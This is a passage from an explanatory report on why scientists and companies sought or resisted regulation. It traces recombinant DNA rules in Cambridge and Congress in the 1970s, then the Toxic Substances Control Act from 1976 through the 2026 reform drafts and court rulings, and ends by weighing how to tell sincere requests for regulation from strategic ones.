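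On February 7, 1977, the council defeated Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations 9 to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It required the weakened EK2 bacteria for all P3 experiments and banned anything more dangerous. Laboratories had to try to detect whether their bacteria survived in workers' guts. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory. If NIH relaxed its rules for an experiment, a city committee still had to approve the change.

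The board's decision is evidence against the fear that ordinary citizens would forbid what they did not understand. But the moratorium held up Harvard's biologists for seven months while competitors elsewhere kept working. Chira, in *Red Tape and DNA*, reports that in the spring of 1977 University of California researchers made a discovery that a Harvard laboratory said it could have pursued without the ban. Chira does not name the discovery, but it was probably the cloning of the rat insulin gene.

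Other places were considering their own rules. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists six towns and cities and two states, Maryland and New York, that eventually regulated the research. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it as a limit on academic freedom. The veto came only after "furious lobbying" by biologists such as Norton Zinder, a member of Berg's 1974 committee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. New York passed a law the following year.

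### Senator Kennedy's bill

The demand for a federal law began with the gap the biologists had left in 1974. In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend the Guidelines to all research, public and private. A committee of federal agencies, led by NIH, then looked for an existing law that would do this. Fredrickson (1977), the director of NIH, reported in his *Summary Statement* to the Senate that the committee had found new legislation necessary, so he was himself asking for a statute.

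Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, counts 12 bills in the Congress of 1977–78. One of the earliest, from Senator Dale Bumpers, would have allowed a year in prison. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in April 1977 and then rewrote it. His version took authority from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which included NIH, and gave it to an independent commission that would set safety standards, license laboratories and employ inspectors. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* puts the maximum fine at $10,000 a day for each violation.

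Biologists could not hold six of the commission's 11 seats. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that the Senate report considered HEW the wrong regulator because NIH, which was part of HEW, paid for much of the research. The objection was sensible, since an agency that wants its grants to produce discoveries may be reluctant to slow the research.

Kennedy's bill differed from the other rules mainly in who would have controlled them:

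| | Who sets the standards | Who must obey | Penalty | Stricter local rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | NIH, on the advice of a scientific committee | NIH grant holders | Loss of grants | Allowed |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | NIH, with additions by the city | Everyone in the city | $200 a day; closure | This is one |
| Kennedy's bill, 1977 | Commission with a majority of non-biologists | Everyone | Up to $10,000 a day per violation; loss of license | Allowed |
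| House interim bill, 1978 | HEW, starting from the NIH Guidelines | Everyone | $5,000; loss of grants; court order | Only if necessary for health or the environment |

### Who lobbied, and for what

Few biologists paid much attention to Congress at first. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties. Two weeks later they attended an acrimonious public forum at the National Academy of Sciences. Fredrickson writes that this ended any remaining indifference.

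Many researchers then asked for a federal law, according to Fields. They wanted uniform national rules because Cambridge and other places had begun to make their own. They turned against Kennedy's bill when it would have created a powerful new regulator without protecting them from local rules.

Joshua Lederberg, who had warned at Asilomar that one panel's recommendations might turn into legislation, argued for preemption in a letter to Kennedy. Lederberg (1977) complained that if every town reopened the debate, scientists would never know what the law required of them. He proposed that federal law govern hazards to the whole country and local law cover special burdens on a particular community. The division was reasonable in principle, but an epidemic that began in Cambridge would have been both a national hazard and a special burden on the city.

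Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis biologist, organized more than two dozen scientific societies behind a common set of principles. The societies wanted HEW to keep authority and be able to change the standards as needed, and they wanted researchers to hold a substantial share of the seats on local safety committees. A House bill met most of these conditions, so the societies did not oppose all legislation. Halvorson complained that Kennedy's bill gave too much authority to laypeople. This was true of the national commission but much less true of the local committees. On those committees, outsiders would have had a third of the seats and employees another third, and the institution could have filled the rest as it liked.

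Harvard lobbied hardest for preemption. It formed Friends of DNA with two other universities, and the group hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Chira writes that Harvard withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment weakened preemption, and a committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff called Harvard's lobbying arrogant, but its administrators disputed this. Environmental groups lobbied against preemption, and Kennedy agreed that a community should be free to set stricter rules.

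In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum he wrote as a House staff member, Zimmerman notes that nobody had proposed safety standards other than the NIH Guidelines. If he is right, the dispute was almost entirely about who would control the standards. Researchers had accepted the restrictions, but they did not want a commission, a city council or a court to decide how they should change.

### The case against a statute

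The biologists argued that they had overstated the risk, that a statute would be hard to revise as they learned more, and that scientific inquiry should be free from political control. In their view, NIH's rules were already more than enough.

Halvorson supported the claim about risk with four years of experience, in which he said adding foreign DNA to bacteria had either reduced their ability to cause disease or left it unchanged. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, replied that NIH had no program to measure the danger and was weakening its rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". Scientists' growing confidence was weak evidence of safety by itself, because they also wanted to get on with their experiments.

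A detailed statute would have been hard to revise, but Kennedy's bill left the standards to the commission, and the House interim bill would have let the secretary of HEW exempt harmless experiments by a simple order. NIH itself took two years, starting in January 1977, to revise the Guidelines and put the new version into effect. Fredrickson admits that the original Guidelines had no procedure for changing them, and environmental reviews and public hearings caused further delay. The biologists' better argument was that a commission with a majority of non-biologists might be slow to relax the rules even when it had the power to.

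The appeal to free inquiry had a similar difficulty. The biologists had already accepted NIH's ban on certain experiments, so they could not consistently claim that all research should be free of outside limits. They could still object to giving politicians the power to ban research, because a politician might use safety as an excuse to stop work he disliked for other reasons. Lederberg warned Kennedy that people were already raising issues unrelated to infection in local debates.

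Kennedy mainly challenged the legitimacy of the process, saying that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy and "making it in private". The conference had admitted journalists, but its organizers had chosen the participants and the questions. Fredrickson held a public hearing on the draft Guidelines in February 1976, although many scientists resented it. By then the committee had already written the rules, which limited what the public could change.

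Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, has more recently criticized the use of Asilomar as a model. He argues that the model lets scientists decide which risks count as real and when a technology is ready for public discussion, leaves everyone else to react, and makes questions about the technology's purpose and who should control it look like distractions. This criticism would apply even if the biologists had judged the laboratory hazards perfectly. But it does not show that Kennedy's commission would have handled questions of purpose and control any better, since the commission's job was also to regulate safety.

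### Testing the danger

Many scientists changed their minds about the laboratory hazards after a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Infectious disease specialists, many of whom had taken no part in writing the Guidelines, reviewed what was known about K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from their guts within days. Researchers had also tried and failed to make it dangerous by adding genes from disease-causing bacteria. The participants concluded that a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic.

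Some participants complained afterward that the workshop's published summary had neglected the possibility that a dying bacterium might still pass its new DNA to a hardier one in the gut. According to Fredrickson, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that such transfers from K-12 were rare, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. He later wrote that the molecular biologists would have done better to consult experts on infection much earlier. By keeping control of the discussion, they had probably ended up with stricter rules than they needed.

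Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the danger directly. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that even a tiny dose leaves antibodies in the blood. Their team joined the virus's DNA to plasmids and to the bacterial virus lambda, put the combinations into K-12, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and then tested the mice for antibodies. Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on plasmids did not infect the mice. Injected lambda particles carrying two copies of the viral DNA end to end infected some mice, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

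Critics could point out that cloned DNA had caused an infection. But the experiment was designed to make infection easy to detect, and cloning had still made the virus much less infectious than it was in nature. It also tested only one virus in one kind of animal, so it could not settle the risk for every gene. A court did not clear the way for the study until March 1978, after a lawsuit to block it. The main papers appeared a year later, two months after NIH had relaxed its rules, so the published mouse results cannot explain that decision, though the Falmouth meeting can help to explain it.

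### How the bills died

Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977. Xconomy attributes the legislation's failure partly to animosity between the chairman of a House committee and the chairman of the subcommittee shaping the bill. Zimmerman blames both scientists who misunderstood administrative law and the large number of amendments about procedural details. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the potential benefits of the research, such as bacteria that could make human insulin, weakened the demand for regulation.

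The breach at UCSF, where a researcher had used a plasmid before NIH certified it, could have revived that demand. It became public that autumn, and a Senate subcommittee questioned Boyer, Fredrickson and others in November. The laboratory had destroyed the clones and started again with another plasmid, and there was no sign that anyone had been harmed. But NIH had learned of the breach from a reporter. Its recombinant DNA office had no inspectors, only a director and one assistant, who seldom kept records of telephone calls. The episode convinced even Fredrickson that NIH could not rely on scientists' good behavior alone.

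In early 1978 House members proposed a simpler bill, a two-year interim law. Fredrickson endorsed it, and a House committee approved it, as Chira reported in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*. But preemption was still in dispute. Harvard wanted strong preemption, which Kennedy would not accept, and he was reportedly losing interest in legislation by then. None of the bills became law.

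Lobbying probably did more to stop Kennedy's commission than to stop the interim bill, which NIH supported and which gave scientists much of what they wanted. As the experiments came to seem safer, Congress had less reason to settle the argument over local rules, and biologists had less reason to accept a federal law in order to get uniform ones.

### Compliance without a statute

The revised Guidelines, which took effect on January 2, 1979, exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others, and gave universities more responsibility for supervision. In return, HEW added more public members to the advisory committee, and its secretary took over the power to appoint them. Biologists had avoided Kennedy's commission, but they no longer held nearly all the seats on the committee.

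The NIH relaxed its rules further, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the NIH rules delayed the research by two or three years at most.

Companies still had no general legal duty to follow the Guidelines. HEW's secretary asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and others to use their existing powers over private research. Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the NIH committee their proposals for large-scale production. They had good reason to cooperate because they could not sell insulin without FDA approval. The committee sometimes had to consider closing its meetings to protect the companies' trade secrets, which made its work harder for the public to check.

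In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for a plant partly because the city had already debated DNA research and settled on rules, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980). The city council then reconvened its citizens' board because manufacturing was different from research. Biogen's executives became less confident, but their first choice suggests that a company may prefer strict but predictable rules to none. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) still required everyone in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines.

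NIH could punish violations severely. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorization. NIH penalized him on his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. But NIH could punish only the violations it learned about, and it had learned of an alleged violation at Harvard from a local citizen. The inspectors Kennedy proposed would have had the job of looking for violations, though they might have missed these cases too.

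### What the lack of accidents can show

Recombinant DNA research caused no epidemic. By 1982 many people believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

A clean record is much stronger evidence against a common danger than against a rare one. Suppose laboratories do 10,000 experiments without an accident. If each experiment had a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing one, the chance of such a record would be only about 5 percent, so the true risk is probably lower. But if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an epidemic, there would still be a 90 percent chance of having seen none. That risk would be alarming if the field went on to do millions of experiments.

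The precautions may also have prevented some accidents, but they became a less likely explanation for the absence of accidents once NIH relaxed the rules and the research expanded without any sign of an epidemic. The later record, together with Falmouth and the mouse experiments, is strong evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA work was safe. Fredrickson warns against using that record to judge the decisions of 1975, because nobody at Asilomar could have known it.

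The record is much weaker evidence of whether the biologists were right to resist a statute. If their experiments were nearly harmless, no epidemic would have followed under the NIH guidelines, under Kennedy's commission or under no rules.

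## Why US chemical makers backed a stronger chemicals law and then sought to change it

The biologists of 1977 would have accepted a federal law that displaced local rules, but Congress never passed one. US chemical makers got such a law, at least in part, in 2016, when Congress strengthened the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council (ACC), supported the stronger version but within ten years was asking Congress to amend it.

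### When a stricter national rule is cheaper

Suppose a company sells a product in every state. A weak national law costs it $1 million a year, and each state rule adds $2 million for separate testing, labels and stock. A strict national law would cost $10 million a year but override the state rules. With four state rules, the company pays $9 million under the weak law and prefers to keep it, but a fifth raises the total to $11 million and makes the strict law cheaper. If the strict law leaves some state rules in place, the company gains only if the law overrides at least five. The company will also count state rules it expects, so it may ask for the strict law before the fifth state has acted.

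Many companies, though, redesign a product for the strictest state and sell that version everywhere, as *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) explains. After Maine banned BPA, an ingredient of some plastics, under a law on children's products, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from its whole range. One small state can in effect set the rule for the country. Preemption gives such a company a different regulator, and the company may have more influence with Congress and the EPA than with legislators in Maine.

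### DuPont in 1976 and 1980

State laws were not yet the main concern when Congress wrote TSCA. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, thought the industry's habit of publicly fighting environmental laws was counterproductive. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, he told Richard Heckert, then a senior vice president, in 1976 to work with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the bill. DuPont was resisting limits on CFCs at the same time.

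Shapiro later called the result "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had fought to the death, but he didn't say whether he meant better for the public or for DuPont. His claim is hard to check because Maxwell and Briscoe don't identify any provision that Heckert changed.

The finished law left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market without any safety testing. A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, and the EPA then had a short time to review it. This roughly fits Yandle's prediction that companies would want strict rules for new entrants and exemptions for existing operations. But DuPont was also a leading inventor of new chemicals, so the review burdened its own laboratories as well as newcomers.

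In 1980 DuPont went further and broke with its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, over Superfund, the law on cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites. DuPont endorsed Congressman Jim Florio's version, which made companies pay for the clean-up. It is harder to see how the company stood to gain from this. A large company can bear such costs more easily than a small one, but a large, old chemical company may also have left a lot of waste. Maxwell and Briscoe treat both decisions as part of Shapiro's general policy of shaping laws instead of opposing them. But these were one company's decisions, and the Superfund dispute shows that the rest of the industry did not share his view.

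### How the asbestos ban failed

TSCA allowed the EPA, after weighing the economic consequences, to restrict an existing chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because nobody seriously doubted that asbestos caused cancer. It began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 issued a rule banning most asbestos products in three stages.

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. According to the ruling, the EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That works out to between about $2.2 million and $5.4 million a life, which does not look outlandish, but the average covers many products, and the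 judges wanted better evidence for individual ones. They objected that the EPA had revealed one of its main methods of estimating exposure only after the public hearings had closed. They also held that the EPA could not ban asbestos without showing that milder restrictions would be inadequate.

The EPA kept only a ban on new uses of asbestos, according to its *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. It did not try to ban another existing chemical under this part of TSCA for decades. Environmental groups and many officials concluded that a law unable to stop asbestos could not stop any chemical.

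Rothschild disagrees with them. Drawing on the EPA's archives, she argues that the agency had the information to put numbers on all the ban's health benefits, and could have justified the ban on cost grounds if it had done so. The agency refused to quantify the benefits fully, and it lost years in a dispute with the White House budget office over whether workplace regulators should handle asbestos. If she is right, the agency's poor case was at least as much to blame as the law. In 2016, however, Congress acted on the more common view that the law was at fault.

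### What self-regulation achieved

Under a weak federal law, the industry relied heavily on its own code. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. The association could in principle expel a company that ignored the codes, but it relied on persuasion and pressure from other members.

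Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the annual reports on toxic releases that US factories must file, for 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and industry would normally release, and compared program members with other chemical companies against that benchmark.

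Members of the program tended to pollute more than comparable companies and did not improve any faster. King and Lenox found some evidence that members improved more slowly. A careless company could enjoy the program's reputation without paying for cleaner factories, like a careless firm that faces no fine in the two-firm game.

The study measured routine releases, so it could not show whether Responsible Care prevented accidents, which were the original worry. Companies reported their own releases, and members may have done so more honestly than nonmembers. Nobody can know how members would have behaved without the program. Still, it is hard to conclude from the results that the code was an adequate substitute for binding rules.

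### Why the industry came to support reform

By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, including bans on flame retardants and on phthalates, which soften plastic. Rothschild writes that the industry pressed Republicans in Congress for uniform federal rules to replace them. In 2009, the American Chemistry Council (ACC), formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association, published its own principles for reforming the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA).

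Besides state laws, chemical makers faced retailers' own lists of unwanted ingredients. In 2013, both Walmart and Target announced policies to move suppliers away from certain chemicals. The European Union had also adopted REACH, a regulation that requires companies to register chemicals and supply safety data before selling them in quantity. US companies that exported to Europe already had to produce those data, so a stricter American law would cost them less than it would cost companies that sold only at home.

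Congress could not override the restrictions set by Walmart or the European Union. It could only give shoppers and retailers a regulator they trusted, so that they would stop suspecting chemicals the EPA had approved. Karyn Schmidt, a lawyer who has represented a trade association, writes in the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) that business wanted a "predictable, reliable, and credible" federal system. The aviation industry wanted pilots licensed in 1926 for a similar reason. The wish for credibility also gave chemical makers a reason to want an EPA with real powers, since few customers would be reassured by an agency that could not ban asbestos.

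### The bargain of 2016

Congress amended TSCA with support from both parties by passing the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. Democrats won their first priority, which was to stop the EPA from weighing costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In return, they agreed to wider preemption of state laws.

| | TSCA of 1976 | After 2016 | What industry obtained |
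| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety standard | "Unreasonable risk", with costs weighed in the decision; the EPA had to choose the least burdensome restriction | The EPA judges risk without regard to cost and must protect vulnerable groups; it still considers costs when choosing restrictions | Congress kept the words "unreasonable risk" instead of requiring proof that a chemical is safe |
| New chemicals | A company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA acted | The EPA must make a finding on every new chemical and restrict those that may pose an unreasonable risk | A 90-day deadline, though with no automatic approval if the EPA missed it |
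| Preemption | The EPA displaced state rules only on the few chemicals it regulated | A restriction or a finding of no unreasonable risk displaces most state restrictions on the uses it covers; states must also generally wait while the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical | National rules, one chemical at a time; older state laws survived, and states could apply for waivers |

Companies also had to pay more of the program's cost. The law let the EPA collect fees of up to a quarter of that cost or $25 million a year, whichever was lower.

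Preemption under this law depends on the EPA evaluating chemicals. If the agency never evaluates a chemical, states can go on restricting it. A company that wants national uniformity therefore has some reason to want a well-funded and reasonably quick EPA, even though it may not like what the agency decides.

Rothschild thinks Democrats made a bad trade, because cost-benefit analysis had not really been the obstacle to banning asbestos. In her view, the industry won preemption by giving up a protection that was worth less than both sides thought.

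### The backlog in new chemicals

The industry's main complaint since 2016 has been about new chemicals. At a House hearing on January 22, 2026, John Carey of the fragrance and nutrition company dsm-firmenich said that companies sent the EPA 593 notices of new chemicals in 2015 and only 154 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). That is a 74 percent decline, though Carey put it at 70 percent.

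Kimberly Wise White of the ACC said more than 80 percent of the reviews then under way had passed the 90-day deadline and 60 percent had been pending for over a year. She added that 70 percent of ACC members had introduced new chemicals abroad because of the delays.

These figures show a serious backlog, but they overstate how long a typical applicant waits, because slow cases stay in the count of open reviews longer than quick ones. If the EPA received ten notices a month, settled nine within a month and took two years over the other, it would have about 33 open cases at any time, 9 easy and 24 hard. About 21 of them, or 64 percent, would be more than 90 days old, even though nine in ten applicants got an answer within a month. Actual delays are probably much worse than in this example, but the share of all applicants who wait more than a year would be a better measure of them.

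Companies may be filing fewer notices to avoid slow and uncertain reviews, as Carey believes, but the EPA also charges higher fees now, and some chemical production might have moved abroad regardless of the law.

The two sides disagree about the cause of the delays. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition, blamed vague wording in the 2016 law, which requires the EPA to restrict a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk under conditions that are "reasonably foreseen". He said the EPA had read these phrases so broadly that it was restricting the vast majority of new chemicals. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports that the agency has restricted even biodegradable substances on its own list of safer ingredients.

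Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, answered that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year and that no new law would work without more resources. Staff losses cannot fully explain the industry's complaints, which go back to 2016. The chemicals office also lost less than the rest of the agency, and it gained positions when the EPA reorganized its research arm, according to National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026).

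Tracey Woodruff, a health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the House hearing that the EPA had approved the vast majority of new chemicals since 2016. They included more than 600 PFAS, a family of very persistent compounds, which the agency allowed under an exemption for small volumes. She and the industry could both be right, since the EPA can review chemicals slowly and still approve nearly all of them.

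### The drafts of 2026

The EPA's power to charge fees under TSCA was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress had to take up the law again to renew that power, which gave the industry a chance to ask for other changes. The House and Senate held five hearings from 2025 onward, and Republicans in each chamber released a draft bill.

The House draft of January 15 would change much of the law, including its rules on testing, new chemicals and existing chemicals. The EPA would have to assign a health assessor to a new chemical within ten days, meet the applicant within 30, and explain any missed deadline. The EPA would also review only the uses and exposures the applicant had identified, instead of every use it could reasonably foresee. If a company described a chemical as an industrial solvent, for example, the EPA might not consider what would happen if someone later put it in a household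 cleaner. In a statement reported in Chemical Processing's *ACC Backs House Bill Aimed at Reforming TSCA Reviews* (2026), the ACC praised the draft and called for predictable, science-based reviews that would help US manufacturers compete.

The February 26 Senate draft deals almost entirely with new chemicals. Current law requires that a chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk, while the draft would require only that it "is not likely to present" one, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. The draft would also exempt some chemicals that companies make in small volumes or expect to release in small amounts, and some that are even marginally less toxic than a chemical already on the market. That comparison could be a weak test of safety, because so many chemicals on the market have never gone through safety testing.

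Freedhoff supported parts of the Senate draft, such as quicker reviews of chemicals very similar to existing ones. But she warned that other parts would let chemicals onto the market without EPA review, or stop the agency from getting the data it needed. Several Democratic senators were willing to make reviews faster, but none of them fully endorsed the draft. Some environmental groups opposed reopening the law at all, arguing that the EPA had barely begun to apply the 2016 amendments and that courts were still interpreting them. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken TSCA, saying that weakening it would expose children to toxic chemicals, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

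With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments. A spending law signed on September 2 extended the EPA's fee authority only until December 11, 2026 (Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026)). Democrats then won both chambers in November. The outgoing Congress may still renew the fee authority, but the National Law Review expects no larger changes from it. Any later amendments will need support from both parties.

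### What industry won in court

The industry has had more success with existing chemicals, without needing Congress. The dispute began when the EPA changed how it judged risk. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, the agency examined 53 uses of methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, one by one. It assumed that workers used protective equipment properly, and still found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the uses. In 2022, under Biden, it made a single finding for the chemical as a whole and stopped assuming that workers used protective equipment properly. A 2024 rule based on that finding phased out all but 13 uses.

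On September 15, 2026, the same appeals court that had rejected the asbestos ban struck down both the EPA's finding on methylene chloride and its rule. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) reports that three judges unanimously held that the EPA must judge each use separately and must consider protective equipment where there is good evidence that workers use it. They also faulted the agency for not properly considering alternatives to a ban. The EPA had set a short-term exposure limit of 16 parts per million, while the workplace regulator's limit was 125. The judges criticized the EPA for relying on one study of twelve people, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*.

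Rothschild had warned in 2023 that the 2016 amendments left the old problems in place, and this decision supports her view. Congress had removed costs from the EPA's risk finding, but the agency still lost because the judges found its evidence inadequate.

The EPA had already proposed in September 2025 to go back to judging each use of a chemical separately. It sent the final version to the White House for review on November 4, 2026, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). The ACC is also challenging the EPA's rule on another solvent, trichloroethylene, in a different court, and the agency has asked that court to wait while it reconsiders the rule.

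On November 19, however, another panel of the same appeals court dismissed a challenge to the EPA's 2024 rule on chrysotile, the type of asbestos still in industrial use, because the trade associations had not presented evidence that the rule harmed any of their members. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the rule was lawful, so the restrictions remain in force.

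### Did industry want only preemption?

The ACC probably would not have backed a stronger EPA without preemption, since every state could still have added its own restrictions. Chemical makers had been pressing for preemption, and Democrats conceded it to win Republican votes.

But preemption was probably not the industry's only aim, because it accepted a law with remarkably little of it. Older state laws survived, and states can still act on any chemical the EPA has not taken up. In *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises manufacturers, describes an "expanding universe" of state rules ten years after the law passed and is surprised that the Senate draft does nothing about preemption. Senators wrote that draft, so it is imperfect evidence of what companies want. But the ACC's own arguments in 2026 were mostly about getting new chemicals approved, which has little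 to do with state law. Companies also wanted customers to trust the EPA, which preemption could not achieve.

The industry's lawsuits sometimes work against uniformity. If a court strikes down an EPA restriction, presumably no federal rule on that chemical remains to displace state rules. The manufacturers of methylene chloride have escaped a strict national rule but may now face new state rules. They apparently thought that risk was worth taking, which suggests that a federal rule's strictness can matter more to a company than whether it is the only rule.

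### Did the EPA depart from the bargain?

Industry representatives say they kept their side of the deal in 2016 and that the EPA then applied the law more harshly than anyone had agreed to. Their best witness on new chemicals is Dimitrios Karakitsos, who was the lead chemicals staffer on the Senate committee that negotiated the law. He testified at the House hearing that Congress had not intended to change how the EPA reviewed new chemicals and had based the wording on the agency's practice at the time.

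The law's text is hard to reconcile with his recollection. Before 2016 the EPA could let a new chemical through by doing nothing, and afterward it had to make a finding on each one. That change alone would have meant more work and delay, even if the agency had read every phrase as the industry wished. Engler's complaint about ambiguous wording also weakens the charge that the EPA broke a promise, because it suggests that Congress never clearly made one. Negotiators may have chosen vague words because both parties could vote for them.

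The charge is stronger for existing chemicals, where the appeals court found the law clear and the EPA had abandoned its earlier method of judging each use separately. Under the 2016 law, a final finding that a use is safe can override state restrictions on it. The EPA cleared 6 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride under the earlier method, but none when it made a single finding against the whole chemical, so companies lost some of the preemption they had bargained for.

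The choice of method made less difference to the judgment of risk, because even by the method the industry preferred, the EPA had found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses, or 89 percent. Only one appeals court has ruled on the question, and cases on similar rules are pending in two others.

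## How to tell a sincere request from a strategic one

We cannot tell from the chemical makers' lawsuits whether they wanted the whole 2016 law or only the parts that suited them. We would need to know whether they would have supported the law if it had not benefited them.

A request is sincere if the firm or scientist would still make it without any private advantage, such as higher sales, weaker rivals, fewer lawsuits or a better reputation, while still bearing the burden of obeying the rule. The burden matters because supporting a rule that imposes none takes very little concern for the public.

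Suppose a rule would cost a company 5 to obey and bring it private advantages worth 8. If its managers value the benefit to the public at 6, they would ask for the rule even without the private advantages, since 6 is more than 5. If they value the public benefit at 2, they ask only because of the private advantages. In both cases, outsiders see the same request and the company comes out 3 ahead. Evidence that a company profits from a rule therefore cannot show whether its request was sincere or strategic.

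### Why outsiders have to guess

A direct test of sincerity would remove the company's private advantages from the proposed rule and see whether the company still asked for it. Legislators occasionally come close when they amend a bill. When an amendment weakened preemption in a House bill on recombinant DNA, Harvard withdrew its support, which suggests that preemption was a large part of what it wanted. But most amendments change several things at once, and a company can give a respectable reason for disliking any of them.

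People in the same company may also want a rule for different reasons. Its scientists may think the product is dangerous, its lawyers may want to know what the law requires, and its sales staff may want to hurt a competitor. If the scientists' concern alone would not have led the company to ask for the rule, the request depended on private advantage, even though some of its supporters were sincere. DuPont's managers considered the public credit the company could gain in the same week that they responded to the new findings on ozone, and some of them may not have known which consideration decided the matter.

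### What outsiders can check

A company that asks for a rule before anyone has threatened one is probably not trying to head off a worse one. Most requests come after a threat, when timing is weak evidence of motive because the same discovery can alarm both the company and its regulator. Whether the company keeps asking after the threat goes away is better evidence. If it does, it must have had some other reason for asking, unless it expects the threat to return.

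The cost of the rule also matters, especially who pays it. A request for limits on one's own most valuable work is hard to explain as a trick. But a company may be able to pass its costs on to customers, or may expect its rivals to pay more, so it is useful to compare its costs with theirs over several years.

Vague support commits a company to very little, since the company can favor "reasonable" rules and call every actual bill unreasonable. If the company names a limit, a date and a penalty, critics can hold it to them. But Yandle's bootleggers also cared a great deal about details, so a specific request is good evidence that the asker really wants a rule, but poor evidence of why.

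Private papers are usually the best evidence of motive, because managers have less reason to impress one another than to impress the public. Outsiders mostly get these papers through lawsuits, leaks or deception, so a company with determined enemies looks worse than an equally calculating one that nobody has investigated.

The last sign is how the asker behaves once the rule exists and is expensive to obey. A company that sues the regulator was not necessarily insincere, since agencies sometimes exceed their powers. The lawsuit is stronger evidence of insincerity if the company is challenging something it had asked for, or something that was plainly in the law when the company praised it.

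### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Nearly all the requests described so far led to a binding rule of some kind, and looking mostly at successes may make the people who asked seem better than they were. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, got the law it wanted but had an unusually bad reputation and later fought part of what the law allowed. ExxonMobil endorsed a tax that Congress never passed.

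Philip Morris at first opposed regulation. When the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the company and four other manufacturers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in March 2000. But *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009), a law student's critique of the bill, reports that Philip Morris had already decided that February to support what it called sensible regulation. The company kept asking for regulation for nine years after the ruling removed the immediate threat.

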